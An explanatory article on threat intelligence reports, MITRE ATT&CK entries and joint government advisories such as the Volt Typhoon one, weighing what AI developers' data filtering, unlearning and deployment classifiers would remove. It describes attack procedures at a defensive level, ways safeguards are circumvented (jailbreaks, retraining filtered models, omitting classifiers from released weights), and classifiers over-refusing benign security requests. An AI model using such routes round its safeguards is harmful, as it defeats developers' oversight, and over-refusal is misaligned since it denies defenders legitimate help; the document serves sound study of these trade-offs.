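# MITRE ATT&amp;CK and threat intelligence reports: defensive texts built from attack detail, and what AI filters would do to them

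## What threat intelligence reports are and how AI filters meet them

Threat intelligence is information about attackers that helps an organisation prevent an intrusion or notice one sooner. Much of it is shared in written reports, in which security companies and government agencies describe who was probably responsible for a real break-in, what the intruders did and in what order, and how others could spot the same thing on their own networks. *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), published by the US standards institute, defines such reports as mostly prose documents about attackers, their behaviour and the systems and information they target. The reports are published so that one organisation's detection becomes another's prevention, a phrase the guide takes from Tony Sager of the Center for Internet Security.

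A report can only do that if it describes the attack in enough detail for a stranger to recognise it. AI developers have begun to remove or block text about attacks because they do not want their models to help anyone carry one out, and the paragraphs that concern them are the same ones that make an attack recognisable.

### From a phishing email to a published report

*A SoK for SoCs* (Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2026), a study of how organisations produce threat intelligence, starts with an invented intrusion. An employee opens a PDF attached to a plausible email, and a script inside it fetches malware from a remote server. The malware contacts a command-and-control server, which the attackers use to send it instructions, and scans the internal network. It finds a database service still vulnerable to Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December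 2021. It gets in and sends gigabytes of sensitive data out over an encrypted connection on an unusual port.

Three sensors detect parts of the attack. A sandbox, which opens suspicious files in isolation to see what they do, identifies the PDF. An intrusion detection system flags the traffic to the command-and-control server, and monitoring software on the company's machines logs the scanning. The scenario lists no sensor for the theft itself. Investigators would probably reconstruct it from firewall logs, which record times, addresses and port numbers.

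Analysts turn these traces into two sorts of statement. An indicator of compromise (IOC) is a concrete trace of an intrusion, such as an IP address, a domain name or a file hash. Tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs) describe behaviour at three grains: the attacker's aim, the general method, and the specific way of carrying it out. Getting a first foothold is a tactic, emailing a malicious attachment is a technique, and sending a PDF whose script downloads the malware from elsewhere is a procedure. For the invented case, a report might hold roughly this:

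| Step | Indicators | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The employee opens the attachment | Hash of the PDF, subject line of the email | First access through an emailed document with a script inside |
| The script fetches the malware | Address of the download server, hash of the malware | Delivery in two stages |
| The malware asks for instructions | Domain name and IP address of the server, any oddity in the traffic | Repeated contact with an outside machine |
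| The malware scans the network | Few that are specific to this attacker | One office computer querying many internal machines |
| The attackers enter the database service | Log entries from the attempt | Use of a known flaw on an internal system |
| The data leaves | Destination address and port | A large encrypted transfer to an unfamiliar destination |

A finished report includes more than this. Zeltser's *Cyber Threat Intelligence Report Template* has a summary for people who will read nothing else, a profile of the attacker, and a table of techniques keyed to MITRE ATT&CK, followed by the indicators, recommended defences, detection rules that a reader can load into monitoring software, and the argument for who was behind the attack. ATT&CK is a public catalogue of attacker behaviour, and *MITRE ATT&CK*, by Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, describes it as widely used in detection, threat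 hunting and attack simulation.

Before releasing a report, analysts also have to remove anything that would expose the victim. Of the 18 practitioners Vasan and colleagues surveyed, 17 called this a recurring difficulty. They described the work as largely manual and saw its most tedious parts as good candidates for AI, although only three of them used language models. In the pilot tests that followed, recent models separated malicious traces from harmless noise better than fixed rules did, but recovered only a fraction of the indicators in the evidence. The raw evidence almost never becomes public, so the published report is usually the only account of the attack available outside the victim's security team, including to language models trained on web text.

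### Who reads which part

Practitioners sort threat intelligence by who reads it and how far ahead they need to look. O'Reilly's *Generating Intelligence*, a textbook chapter, distinguishes three levels. Strategic reports help senior decision-makers with long-term choices, operational reports inform the people who run security over the near to medium term, and tactical reports describe the current situation. In common usage, the operational level covers campaigns and tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), while the tactical level consists largely of indicators.

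After the invented intrusion, the board would want to know that a criminal group has started targeting companies in its sector. The security manager would want to know the group's methods to decide what to log and which systems to patch first. The analyst on shift would want the addresses and hashes to block that afternoon.

The labels for types of threat intelligence vary between sources. In *Threat Intelligence*, a paper from the security firm MWR with support from two British government bodies, Chismon and Ruks use "operational" only for warnings of a specific, imminent attack, which private companies seldom obtain. They put TTPs under "tactical" and indicators under a fourth heading, "technical". They also note that a single white paper on an attack group can contain almost every type, with the suspected sponsor and targeted industry in the text, the methods further on and the hashes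 in an appendix. A filter that accepts or rejects whole documents therefore has to treat the paragraph for the board and the account of the break-in the same way.

### The Pyramid of Pain

Some indicators stay useful much longer than others. The standard explanation is David Bianco's *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013), a blog post written after the security company Mandiant published its report on the hacking group APT1. Bianco complained that almost nobody was using the report's indicators effectively. Defenders talked about the long list of domain names and passed over the data on how the group's tools behaved. The pyramid ranks indicators by how much trouble it causes an attacker when defenders can detect and respond to them quickly.

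Hashes are at the bottom. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and two different files practically never share one, so a match is extremely reliable evidence. But flipping a single bit in an unused part of the PDF produces a completely different hash. An attacker can do that for every victim, so Bianco doubts that hashes are always worth tracking.

IP addresses come next. A reasonably advanced attacker changes them at will, and one who works through an anonymising service may change them without noticing. Chismon and Ruks cite research that compared three popular feeds of suspicious addresses, with more than 20,000 entries in all, and found an overlap as low as 1 per cent. They suspect this is partly because attackers use vast numbers of addresses and partly because many of the listed ones are worthless.

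Domain names are a little harder for an attacker to change. Each new one must be registered, paid for and hosted, and may take a day or two to become visible across the internet. But plenty of providers ask few questions, and many charge nothing.

Attackers begin to lose time when defenders block network and host artifacts. These are distinctive traces in traffic or on a machine, such as a malformed browser identifier or a configuration entry that one piece of malware always creates. The attackers have to work out which trace gave them away before they can reconfigure or rebuild the tool, even if the fix itself is trivial.

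Tools are even harder to replace. If defenders can recognise the invented group's malware in all its variants, the group must find or write new malware and learn to use it well.

TTPs are at the top. A defender who watches for one office computer suddenly querying dozens of internal machines doesn't need to know which program is doing it. Bianco's example is pass-the-hash, in which an intruder logs in with a stolen password fingerprint instead of the password. Windows logs can reveal this whatever software the intruder uses. Once defenders can detect a behaviour, the attackers have to learn a new one, which takes longer than changing anything else on the list. If defenders can do this for many behaviours, the attackers must either give up or start from scratch.

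Bianco argues from his experience as a practitioner and does not measure how long attackers take to recover at each level. The top level is also less uniform than the drawing suggests. Phishing with a booby-trapped PDF and phishing with a link to a disguised file both count as TTPs in the post, and swapping one for the other looks easy. Still, the ordering explains why defenders want reports that go beyond lists of addresses. It also points to the trouble with filters, since a reader might learn how to break in from a well-described procedure but not from an IP address.

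### One sentence, two readers

Chismon and Ruks give an example of useful tactical intelligence: attackers often extract readable passwords from a computer's memory with a particular family of tools, then use those passwords to run commands on other machines through a legitimate administration program. A defender who reads this can stop administrators from logging in interactively to ordinary computers and make sure the logs capture that program, but a novice intruder can also learn from it which two steps go together. Deleting this detail to hinder the intruder would also remove the information the defender needs to decide what to log.

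Text or ability that serves both sides in this way is dual use. Nearly everything in security is dual use, so the label alone is little help in judging risk. The more useful measure is uplift, which is how much more an attacker can do with a text or a model than with what was already available. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses Log4Shell as an example in a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, the gain to an attacker would have been large. The same output today scores zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

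On that measure, a model that repeats a published report adds very little, since the attacker could have read the report. It is harder to judge a model that has been trained on thousands of reports and can pick out the procedure that suits a particular network. How much that adds has to be tested, because the topic of the training text does not determine it. A passage can be entirely about an attack and still have low actionability, meaning that a reader could not get far in carrying out an attack with it.

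Penetration testing is the authorised simulation of an attack. Anthropic writes that the legitimate case differs from the harmful one in who does the work and under what authorisation. A request to a running model sometimes includes that information, while a paragraph in a training corpus does not. This is one reason the stage at which a developer intervenes matters.

### Three points at which a developer can act

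Developers can first filter threat intelligence reports at pretraining, when a model learns by predicting text from an enormous corpus. In pretraining filtering, the developer scores documents beforehand with a keyword list or a hazard classifier (a program that labels text or requests as dangerous) and drops those that score too high. Most leading laboratories do some basic version of this, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026).

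Filtering pretraining data is attractive because no prompt can draw out knowledge a model never acquired. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists work on pretraining data among the effective ways to limit what models know about creating cyber attacks, but warns that such experiments are expensive, prone to error and slow to give results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. This makes it harder to use in security, where a developer would want to remove offensive knowledge and keep defensive knowledge. Rathi and Radford note that unwanted passages often sit inside otherwise harmless documents, so removing whole documents also removes good text. This problem likely applies to threat intelligence reports, which use attack detail to help defenders.

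Filtering also does not stop a user from pasting a report into the conversation, and anyone who holds the model's weights can train it on the missing material. *RedSage* (2026) is an example of such training for defence. Its developers continued the pretraining of a general model on security text to build a language model for security work. For the high-quality core of that text, they chose 28,637 samples that included MITRE's frameworks, write-ups of penetration tests, descriptions of hacking techniques and examples of attack payloads. A cautious filter would probably remove much of this material.

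The second opportunity comes after pretraining, when the developer trains the finished model further. Unlearning is meant to make the model stop showing chosen knowledge, while other training teaches it to decline certain requests. ITPro reported that Anthropic had experimented during the training of Claude Opus 4.7 with ways to "differentially reduce" its cyber capabilities. The developer can do this without rebuilding the model or knowing in advance which documents mattered. But Rathi and Radford call it extremely hard to remove a capability once a base model has it, and further training on the missing subject tends to restore the capability quickly.

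In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured how easily a model can relearn filtered knowledge, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed the documents with the most medical content from the training data of a model with about a billion parameters. The model then needed about 100,000 tokens (word fragments) of biomedical text, roughly the length of a short novel, to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. Adding unlearning to the filtering raised that figure only to about 150,000. A third method, which interrupted pretraining every 50 steps to push the model away from medical text, raised it to 2.1 million. These figures do not carry over directly to security, because predicting medical text is only a proxy for knowing medicine, the models were small, and security involves skills as well as facts. But they suggest that someone who can retrain a model can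 overcome filtering with modest effort, and that unlearning adds little protection.

The last opportunity to filter is when the model is in use. The model keeps its knowledge, and a separate classifier screens requests and blocks those flagged as unsafe. Anthropic sets its cyber classifier with what it calls a safety margin, so a request must look very clearly safe to get through, and the company accepts that some harmless ones will be blocked. These false positives are cases of over-refusal.

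A classifier's great advantage is that its owner can change it after launch. Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier with advice from outside experts and retrained it to let more benign questions through. For cybersecurity, Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that in early testing Claude Fable 5.2 blocked about 60 per cent fewer requests than its predecessor, with safeguards that Anthropic describes as equally robust. If the safeguards are equally robust, many of the earlier blocks were unnecessary. A block also need not end the conversation, because an older model answers the cyber requests that Fable's classifier stops. Blocking can vary by customer too, and organisations can apply for access to Mythos, the same underlying model with looser restrictions.

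None of this removes anything from the model, however. A successful jailbreak still extracts whatever the classifier was meant to block, and once a developer releases the weights, anyone running the model can leave the classifier out.

Evidence on how useful the attack detail is, and to whom, is scattered. Some of it is in the defensive documents themselves, the history of the APT1 report, and measurements of how attackers react to publication. AI developers have published case reports on misuse and rules for their classifiers, and there are records of models refusing to help defenders. Training experiments and benchmarks bear on what would be lost by filtering, and defenders' existing rules for sharing sensitive reports offer a precedent for releasing them only to some readers.

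## What an ATT&amp;CK entry says about an attack

Writers of threat intelligence reports take many of their labels for attackers' behaviour from ATT&CK, so the catalogue is a good place to see how much attack detail a defensive text contains. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, built ATT&CK after people in its exercises found they could not describe an attack to each other.

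### From a spreadsheet to version 20

In 2010 MITRE turned part of its working corporate network into a laboratory, the Fort Meade Experiment. Researchers filled it with sensors and looked for ways to detect intruders who were already inside. In periodic exercises, a red team attacked, a blue team defended, and a white team observed. Adam Pennington, who leads the ATT&CK project, describes the 2013 exercise in Help Net Security's *MITRE ATT&CK project leader on why the framework remains vital*. The observers noticed that the red team was not behaving like real attackers, but when they asked it to change, they had no common vocabulary for what it should do instead. They switched to scenarios from honeypots, decoy systems that record what intruders do, and both teams planned around those. The exercise produced an Excel spreadsheet that described intrusion techniques in a common language.

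The names also made it possible to measure detection. According to Strom and colleagues, the researchers mainly wanted to know how well they were detecting documented attacker behaviour, which required a list of it. The red team built its scenarios from the list, and the blue team measured its progress against it. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes ATT&CK as a common language for offence and defence. The attackers in this case were colleagues with permission, but nothing in the text restricts its use to them.

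MITRE released the catalogue to the public in May 2015, with 96 techniques under nine tactics. It began tracking named groups and their software in 2016, and by 2020 the catalogue had expanded beyond Windows to Mac, Linux, phones, cloud services and industrial control systems. In July 2020 MITRE split many techniques into narrower sub-techniques, so counts from before and after that date are not comparable. MITRE's *Updates July 2020* (2020) reports that Enterprise, which covers office networks and cloud services, went from 266 techniques to 156, with 272 sub-techniques beneath them.

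Recent updates to ATT&CK have changed its defensive content as much as its descriptions of attacks. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Unveils ATT&CK v18 With Updates to Detections, Mobile, ICS* (2025) reports that the October 2025 version changed the defensive content most. The April edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) announced that the tactic "Defense Evasion" had been split into Stealth and Defense Impairment. The current version, 20, came out on 13 October 2026. The October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) reports 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in Enterprise, and 182 groups, 971 pieces of software and 61 campaigns across the whole catalogue. The new campaigns include attacks on US water utilities and an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

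### One page, field by field

The invented break-in in the previous section began with a malicious PDF attached to an email. ATT&CK describes this method on its Spearphishing Attachment page, which MITRE's *Phishing* (2020) lists as sub-technique T1566.001. Spearphishing is phishing aimed at a particular person, company or industry.

The tactic field is "Initial Access". A defender can use it to place an alert in the sequence of an intrusion, but an attacker learns nothing from it, since anyone who emails a malicious file already knows why they are doing it. Tactics are also the columns of the ATT&CK matrix, with techniques as the cells underneath, so a security team can mark the cells it can detect and see which of an intruder's aims it would miss.

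A novice could get the outline of the method from the two-paragraph description: a plausible reason to open the file, an icon that makes a program look like a document, instructions for clicking past a warning, and a password on the archive so that the mail scanner cannot inspect its contents. The description includes no sample email, exploit or tool, so it gives an attacker little to act on directly. A defender can use the same description to decide what to teach staff and what the mail gateway should check.

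MITRE deliberately set ATT&CK at this level of detail. Strom and colleagues place it between broad models of an intrusion's phases, which are too coarse to connect an action with a defence, and exploit databases, which often include code but not the circumstances in which anyone would use it. In their examples, process injection, in which an intruder hides code inside a program that is already running, has its own entry because many groups use it and it differs enough from related ways of hiding. MITRE includes SQL injection, which sends commands to a database through a badly written web page, under the broader technique of exploiting a public-facing application and leaves the specifics to other catalogues.

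The procedure examples fill most of the page. There are well over a hundred, nearly all one or two sentences long, and each records that a named group, campaign or piece of malware used the technique. Some give almost no detail, such as the line on APT1, the group in Mandiant's report, which records only that it sent spearphishing emails with malicious attachments. Others are more useful, such as those recording that APT-C-36 put passwords on its archives to get past the email gateway and that FIN4 often sent genuine documents it had stolen, using accounts it had already broken into. A defender can pick out the groups that attack similar organisations and see which file types they favour. An attacker can see what others have tried, but doesn't get the means to do it and usually can't tell whether it worked. Strom and colleagues define this field as the exact way an adversary performs a technique,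 but most of the lines are less specific than that.

The entry then lists seven mitigations, including blocking attachment types that nobody in the organisation needs, checking that a message really comes from the domain it claims, limiting which accounts can open attachments, and training users. A defender can act directly on these settings and policies, but an attacker can also use them to predict which defences a well-run company will have.

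That applies even more to the detection strategy. MITRE's *Detection Strategy for Spearphishing Attachment across OS Platforms* (2025) has one analytic each for Windows, Linux and macOS. On Windows, the defender links four events: a suspicious email arrives, its attachment is saved to disk, an Office program starts a command shell, and something makes an outbound network connection. Any of these might be innocent alone. The entry names the logs that record each event and the values to adjust locally, such as the file types to watch and how close together the events must be. An intruder who reads it learns that defenders may link these events within a time window, but not how long that window is at a given company.

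Strom and colleagues suggest that red teams use ATT&CK to plan operations around the defences a network may have, and to develop methods that common defences would miss. They have authorised testers in mind, but a criminal could use the same page in the same way, and the two fields MITRE wrote for defenders would be the most helpful.

The last field lists more than 300 references. Most are reports by security companies, and the rest include some government alerts, a few indictments and an Amnesty International investigation. Mandiant's APT1 report is number 12. Defenders follow these links to check a claim or to collect the hashes and addresses that ATT&CK leaves out. Attackers can follow them too, and on other pages the links may lead to tools and code repositories, which Strom and colleagues list among the things a technical reference can point to. Most of the operational detail is therefore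 in the linked sources rather than on the page. A developer who kept ATT&CK in a training corpus but filtered out the reports it cites would keep the names of the techniques and lose most of what is known about how particular groups carried them out.

All of this comes from reading the page, which shows how specific it is but not whether it ever helped an intruder or a defender. Showing that would take evidence of what people did after reading it. Any competent phisher knew the page's contents before it became public in 2020, but a beginner may have learned something from it.

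### The rule of observed use

MITRE does not list every attack that somebody could imagine. Strom and colleagues require some evidence of use, and they recognise four grades of it. A technique may be:

- reported, meaning that public sources describe attackers using it;
- reported in non-public sources, while public sources show that the technique exists;
- underreported, meaning that attackers are probably using it but sensitivity about sources keeps the evidence thin or private;
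- unreported, meaning that no source, public or private, shows an attacker using it.

The fourth grade, which looks like a contradiction, lets in published offensive research. MITRE includes this research because, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, new techniques "often get used in the wild quickly". For these entries, MITRE weighs how useful the technique would be and how likely attackers are to adopt it.

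The standard for a group's profile is stricter. Each technique needs a public source that explains how the group used it, and analysts should not fill gaps by guessing. If a report states that malware communicated over HTTP, the protocol of ordinary web traffic, the analyst should not record HTTP's usual port unless the report gives it.

A technique of the first grade therefore cannot be new. Attackers have used it, and others have detected it and published an account, before MITRE's next half-yearly release. The entry should therefore give a capable group almost no uplift. In the fourth grade, attackers may find a method in the catalogue before any of them is known to have tried it, although the research behind it was already public. Attackers do read this literature, and ATT&CK lists the practice as technique T1681.

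Old techniques can still do harm, though. Pennington told Help Net Security that behaviours documented a decade earlier still turn up, because intruders follow fairly routine methods once they are inside. If a technique still works, a beginner who has never heard of it gains as much from a ten-year-old description as from a new one. The rule mostly keeps new techniques out of the catalogue, but it does much less to limit how many people can learn the old ones.

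ATT&CK also includes much that nobody would call dangerous. In the 2020 revision of their paper, Strom and colleagues use the example of ipconfig, a Windows command that displays a computer's network settings. Support staff run it all the time, but ATT&CK includes it because intruders run it too, as part of "living off the land", which means attacking with tools already on the victim's system. An alert for every use would overwhelm analysts, so Strom and colleagues suggest that keeping a record may be enough. They also warn more generally against treating ATT&CK as a checklist.

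### Most groups use the same techniques

If every group had habits of its own, each report would contain methods found nowhere else. *From IOCs to Group Profiles* (Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero, 2025) looks for such habits to find out whether behaviour can identify the group behind an attack, because indicators are so easy to change.

The researchers took the April 2024 version of ATT&CK, which had 152 groups and 839 techniques and sub-techniques, and listed the groups that used each technique. Only 52 groups, or 34 per cent, had even one technique that ATT&CK recorded for no other group. Spearphishing Attachment was the third most common technique, used by 72 groups, nearly half of the total. Some techniques probably appeared unique to one group only because the record was incomplete. For example, ATT&CK linked network denial of service, which means flooding a target with traffic, only to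 the Russian group APT28, though plenty of others have surely used it.

Software was more distinctive. In ATT&CK, 73 per cent of groups had malware that no other group used. To see whether this held more widely, Saha and colleagues added Malpedia, an open catalogue of malware and threat groups that cites about 17 times as many report URLs as ATT&CK, which brought the total to 807 groups. They also searched the reports for the identifiers of techniques and of known software flaws that each group had exploited. With everything combined, 291 of the 807 groups (36 per cent) had at least one behaviour that no other group shared.

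The 64 per cent is easy to misread because 389 of the 807 groups had no recorded behaviour at all, and they make up three quarters of the groups without a distinctive behaviour. Of the other 418, about 70 per cent had something specific to them, usually a piece of software. The figure for techniques is more reliable, because nearly all of ATT&CK's 152 groups have techniques recorded, and still only a third have one that no other group has. That third may be a little low. MITRE lists what a group's malware does on the malware's page and not on the group's, so an unusual technique built into a custom tool would not count as the group's.

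The records are also incomplete, which more careful reading would partly fix. Saha and colleagues searched 920 of the reports that ATT&CK cites for technique identifiers. Only 122 reports, covering 63 groups, contained any, but these named 470 different techniques, while ATT&CK had recorded 451 for all 152 groups. Its contributors had evidently missed techniques in their own sources, which is one reason researchers want to automate mapping reports to techniques.

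The result is discouraging for attribution, and it agrees with a warning from Strom and colleagues against naming a culprit from techniques alone. It is good news for detection, since a company that learns to spot a malicious attachment launching a command shell has a defence against dozens of groups at once. It also matters for uplift, because one more description of a method that 72 groups already use adds little to what attackers can find. Removing a single report would likewise do little to keep a model from learning the method, since other reports describe it too.

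### What only one vendor knows

Suarez-Roman, Marciori and colleagues (2026) measured how much vendors repeat one another's details of attacks in *The CTI Echo Chamber*, and found that they mostly do not. The researchers gathered 13,308 files from ten public collections covering two decades. An OpenAI language model extracted each report's publisher, the attacker, the victims' countries and sectors, the motive, the indicators and any ATT&CK techniques. Two experts checked a sample of 100 reports and found about 95 per cent of the model's answers correct. Removing duplicates left 12,723 records from 1,626 vendors, a term that here includes government agencies and news sites.

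To compare two vendors, the researchers took the attackers that both had written about and divided the number of facts both had published by the number that at least one had published. They counted countries, sectors, motives and technique labels as facts. The average overlap was 23.4 per cent among the 30 most prolific vendors and 1.3 per cent across all vendors. The second figure is unsurprisingly low because most vendors are small and have few reports, so the first is a better guide to how much the large companies duplicate. When the researchers added indicators, the overlap fell further.

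They then asked how many vendors a reader would need to learn everything published about one attacker. For the 100 attackers that appear most often, the most informative vendor typically supplied less than 30 per cent of the known facts, and near-complete coverage took more than 14 vendors. But 55 per cent of all named attackers appeared in only one report in the main set of campaign and malware reports, so a filter that drops that report removes the attacker from the corpus.

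Several things could make the overlap look smaller than it is. Vendors give the same group different names, and although Suarez-Roman and colleagues merged 205 aliases into 49 groups, they treated every remaining name as a separate attacker. A check of large vendors' 2021 publications found only 58 per cent of them in the collection, and some of the missing reports may repeat facts that now seem to have a single source. The measure also ignores the reports' narrative. Two reports can use the same label for a technique but describe different ways of doing it, or describe the same technique when only one labels it. Only 15.9 per cent of the reports listed any techniques, while 66.8 per cent included indicators.

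Even allowing generously for these faults, a large vendor's archive probably contains much that no other vendor has published. If a developer's filter removed all of it, the model would still learn how spearphishing works from ATT&CK and the other companies' reports. But it might never learn that a certain group had spent two years sending Korean word-processor files to one country's ministries. That detail would help an analyst at one of those ministries know what to look for, and it is of little use to an intruder.

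## Government advisories that list attackers' commands

ATT&CK entries cite government alerts as well as vendors' reports. Some of these alerts are much more specific than the entries because they print the commands that intruders typed. Many are joint cybersecurity advisories, free public documents in which several agencies describe an attacker's recent activity and explain how to look for it. In the United States, they usually come from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps protect government networks.

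### Who signs an advisory and what is in it

Seven agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom signed CISA's *People's Republic of China State-Sponsored Cyber Actor Living off the Land*, published in May 2023. It describes Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that had broken into American critical infrastructure. The agencies credit private-sector partners with discovering that the group's activity affected critical infrastructure, and they thank eleven firms, including Microsoft and Mandiant. NSA's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), on intrusions into telecom companies, has 23 signatories from 13 countries, including the foreign intelligence services of Germany and Poland. It lists them as "authoring and co-sealing agencies", so some may have endorsed the text without investigating anything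 themselves.

The parts of an advisory cover the same events at different levels of detail. In the Volt Typhoon advisory, a manager can learn from the summary that the group relies on tools already in Windows. The technical section gives the commands, explains what each one does and tags them with ATT&CK identifiers. The indicators appear in a list and in a downloadable file that security software can read. The advisory also includes detection rules and recommended defences, and ends with a table listing each ATT&CK technique.

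The row for stealing a network's password database, for instance, is a single sentence stating that the group may try to copy the database and crack the passwords. The technical section has the commands for doing so and the traces they leave, which a defender needs to check for the theft.

### Why the Volt Typhoon advisory prints commands

According to CISA and its partners, living off the land made the group's activity look like ordinary administration, avoided setting off monitoring software that reacts to unfamiliar programs, and left little record in Windows logs under default settings. The group also sent much of its traffic through hijacked home and small-office routers near the victim, so connections seemed to come from local internet providers.

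This left defenders little to use from the bottom of the Pyramid of Pain. The intruders brought some software, and the advisory includes eleven file hashes, along with rules for detecting a tunnelling program and web shells, which are small scripts that give an intruder control of a web server. But it has no list of attacker IP addresses, and most of its technical section is about commands. The traces the group left were mostly records of legitimate programs working as designed. Rob Joyce, the NSA's cybersecurity director, overstated this when he described the group as "leaving no trace behind", in a statement in Intelligence Community News' *China state-sponsored cyber actor using built-in network tools to target CI sector*.

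Most of the commands gather information. About two dozen show details such as network settings, accounts and running programs, including ipconfig, the everyday support command that ATT&CK also lists. Others search for saved credentials, relay traffic through the victim's machine or pack files into a password-protected archive. The most serious ones copy the database of account names and password hashes from a domain controller, the server that checks logins for a Windows network. If an intruder steals both that database and the key stored alongside it, the agencies advise treating the entire network as compromised.

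For this theft, the technical section lists five versions of one command to show how the wording and file locations can vary. The agencies give both the full spelling and the abbreviation, which the program also accepts. An analyst who searched the logs only for the full spelling would miss an intruder who typed the short one. Saying only that the group "copies the password database with a built-in tool" would be accurate, but analysts would still have to work out what to search for.

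The advisory describes the traces each command leaves. Copying the database creates folders with predictable names, and a Windows log records where the copy went, which helps if the intruder has since deleted the copy. Setting up a relay adds an entry to the system's configuration. A remote-control tool the group borrowed saves its output in a file with the time in its name, so a defender who finds only that file can still estimate when the intruder was active.

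Many of the searches will fail on a network with ordinary settings, because Windows may not have recorded the commands. The agencies therefore explain which logging options to switch on. If recording everything would cost too much, they suggest starting with domain controllers and machines that face the internet. They also recommend sending copies of the logs to a separate server, since the group deletes the originals. An organisation that then changes its settings can catch the next intrusion but cannot recover commands that Windows never logged.

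The exact wording of a command is also limited as evidence. The agencies caution that ports, file names and folders will differ between victims, and they supply some patterns with wildcards for the parts that vary. An intruder can evade a search for one exact command by renaming a folder, but this does not evade a search for any unexpected use of the program that copies the database.

### When the administrator types the same thing

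Administrators run many of these commands every day, and CISA and its partners warn of this in the summary, in the background section and beside the list of commands. They advise defenders not to treat a match as malicious without further investigation, and to compare it with what is normal on that system. Identifying the account that ran the command and checking what else that account did also helps.

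The agencies write that relays like those Volt Typhoon set up are uncommon in legitimate administration, and that defenders should investigate whenever someone clears the security log. But the advisory gives no false-alarm rates for any of the commands, so a small security team cannot tell from it how many alerts a rule would produce in a week.

In February 2024 the agencies followed with a general guide to living off the land, which the Australian Signals Directorate (2024) also published. It covers Russian as well as Chinese state-sponsored groups and explains the weaknesses in defence that let intruders work this way unnoticed. The authors drew on the earlier advisory and on their own investigations, including one in which the intruders had long-term access and had compromised the domain controller. They evidently thought defenders needed more help than a list of commands.

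The telecom advisory has an even clearer example of a command that both attackers and defenders use. Some Cisco network devices include a small Linux environment, which the intruders used as a workspace and then removed to erase evidence. The NSA and its partners recommend that administrators who do not need the environment remove it with the same command. Where it is in use, they recommend an alert whenever anyone runs the command. A classifier given only the command could not distinguish the intruders' clean-up from the recommended defence.

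### What later advisories include and leave out

The telecom intrusions overlap with activity that security companies call Salt Typhoon. Since at least 2021, the intruders had been breaking into large routers, changing their settings to keep access and using them to reach other networks. The NSA and its partners write that the stolen data could let Chinese intelligence services track people's communications and movements around the world.

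This advisory prints far fewer attacker commands than the Volt Typhoon one. Two short tables list them, with a plain description of each step. The first set captures administrators' login traffic on a router and sends it out. The second creates a user with full control of the Linux system that another kind of router runs on. The agencies say they do not know why the intruders ran one of the commands, which only set a permission to its default value.

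The advisory describes the rest of the behaviour mostly in prose, including habits that a defender can search for, such as the names the intruders gave their capture files and how they numbered ports. Exact commands probably matter less here because a router keeps its configuration. Its first hunting step is to compare the running configuration with the last authorised version, which can reveal an unauthorised change whatever commands the intruder used.

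The telecom advisory is closer to attack instructions in one respect, though. The agencies describe which part of the web interface the intruders contacted to exploit a flaw in Cisco's router software, and how they disguised their requests. These details are probably more useful to someone attacking an unpatched router than a list of Windows commands would be. But the flaw was already public and a patch existed, and the same details help defenders find the disguised requests in their logs and tell patched devices from vulnerable ones.

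The FBI's *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), which the NSA and the US military's Cyber National Mission Force also signed, gives more detail about the group than about its methods. It ties the group to a named company in Nanjing and lists its business partners and eight years of targets, including failed attempts. It also describes the group's scanning platform, which held more than 200 programs for exploiting known flaws and processed over two million tasks on one day in 2024. But the technical section prints neither those programs nor any attacker commands, and it covers how the group first gets into a network in one sentence.

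| | Volt Typhoon, May 2023 | Telecom networks, August 2025 | QTFY, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 7 agencies, 5 countries | 23 agencies, 13 countries | 3 US agencies |
| Attackers' commands | Dozens, many with explanations | Two short tables | None in the technical section |
| IP addresses | None listed | About 90 | Most of a 20-page list of indicators |
| Main help for defenders | What to search for in Windows logs | What to check on routers | Infrastructure to look for, and who runs it |

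The FBI and its partners do not explain why they left commands out. It may be because much of the activity they describe ran on the group's own servers and on hijacked devices, so a victim would have few typed commands to look for. The omission is therefore weak evidence that the agencies have become more cautious.

Long lists of addresses can also be outdated or wrong. Both the telecom and the QTFY advisories tell organisations to vet the addresses before blocking them, because some are years old. The FBI's list is also worth checking for errors. The text and the table give different addresses for what appears to be the same server, and several entries have a last sighting earlier than the first. A company that loaded the list into its firewall without vetting it might block a machine unrelated to the group.

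### A checklist for beginners

A less skilled attacker could use the Volt Typhoon advisory as a checklist. It lists commands that a state-sponsored group used successfully, and explains what the options mean and which steps need administrator rights. It also names five other tools that would obtain the same password database. Even the defensive advice would help an attacker, because it reveals which actions Windows does not record by default.

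The usual reply is that the tools are no secret. Their makers document them for administrators, and the reference list in CISA's advisory links to Microsoft's page on the program that copies the database. Volt Typhoon was already using the commands, so the agencies revealed nothing new to that group. The advisory also focuses on what happens after an intruder gets in, and some of the commands need administrator rights, so a beginner with no access to a network could not do much with them.

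This reply is convincing for the individual commands but weaker for the collection. Manuals explain what programs do for administrators, so a beginner who read every Windows manual would still not know which few functions a capable intruder chooses. The advisory shows which ones, and that would probably be most useful to someone who has bought stolen credentials and does not know what to do next.

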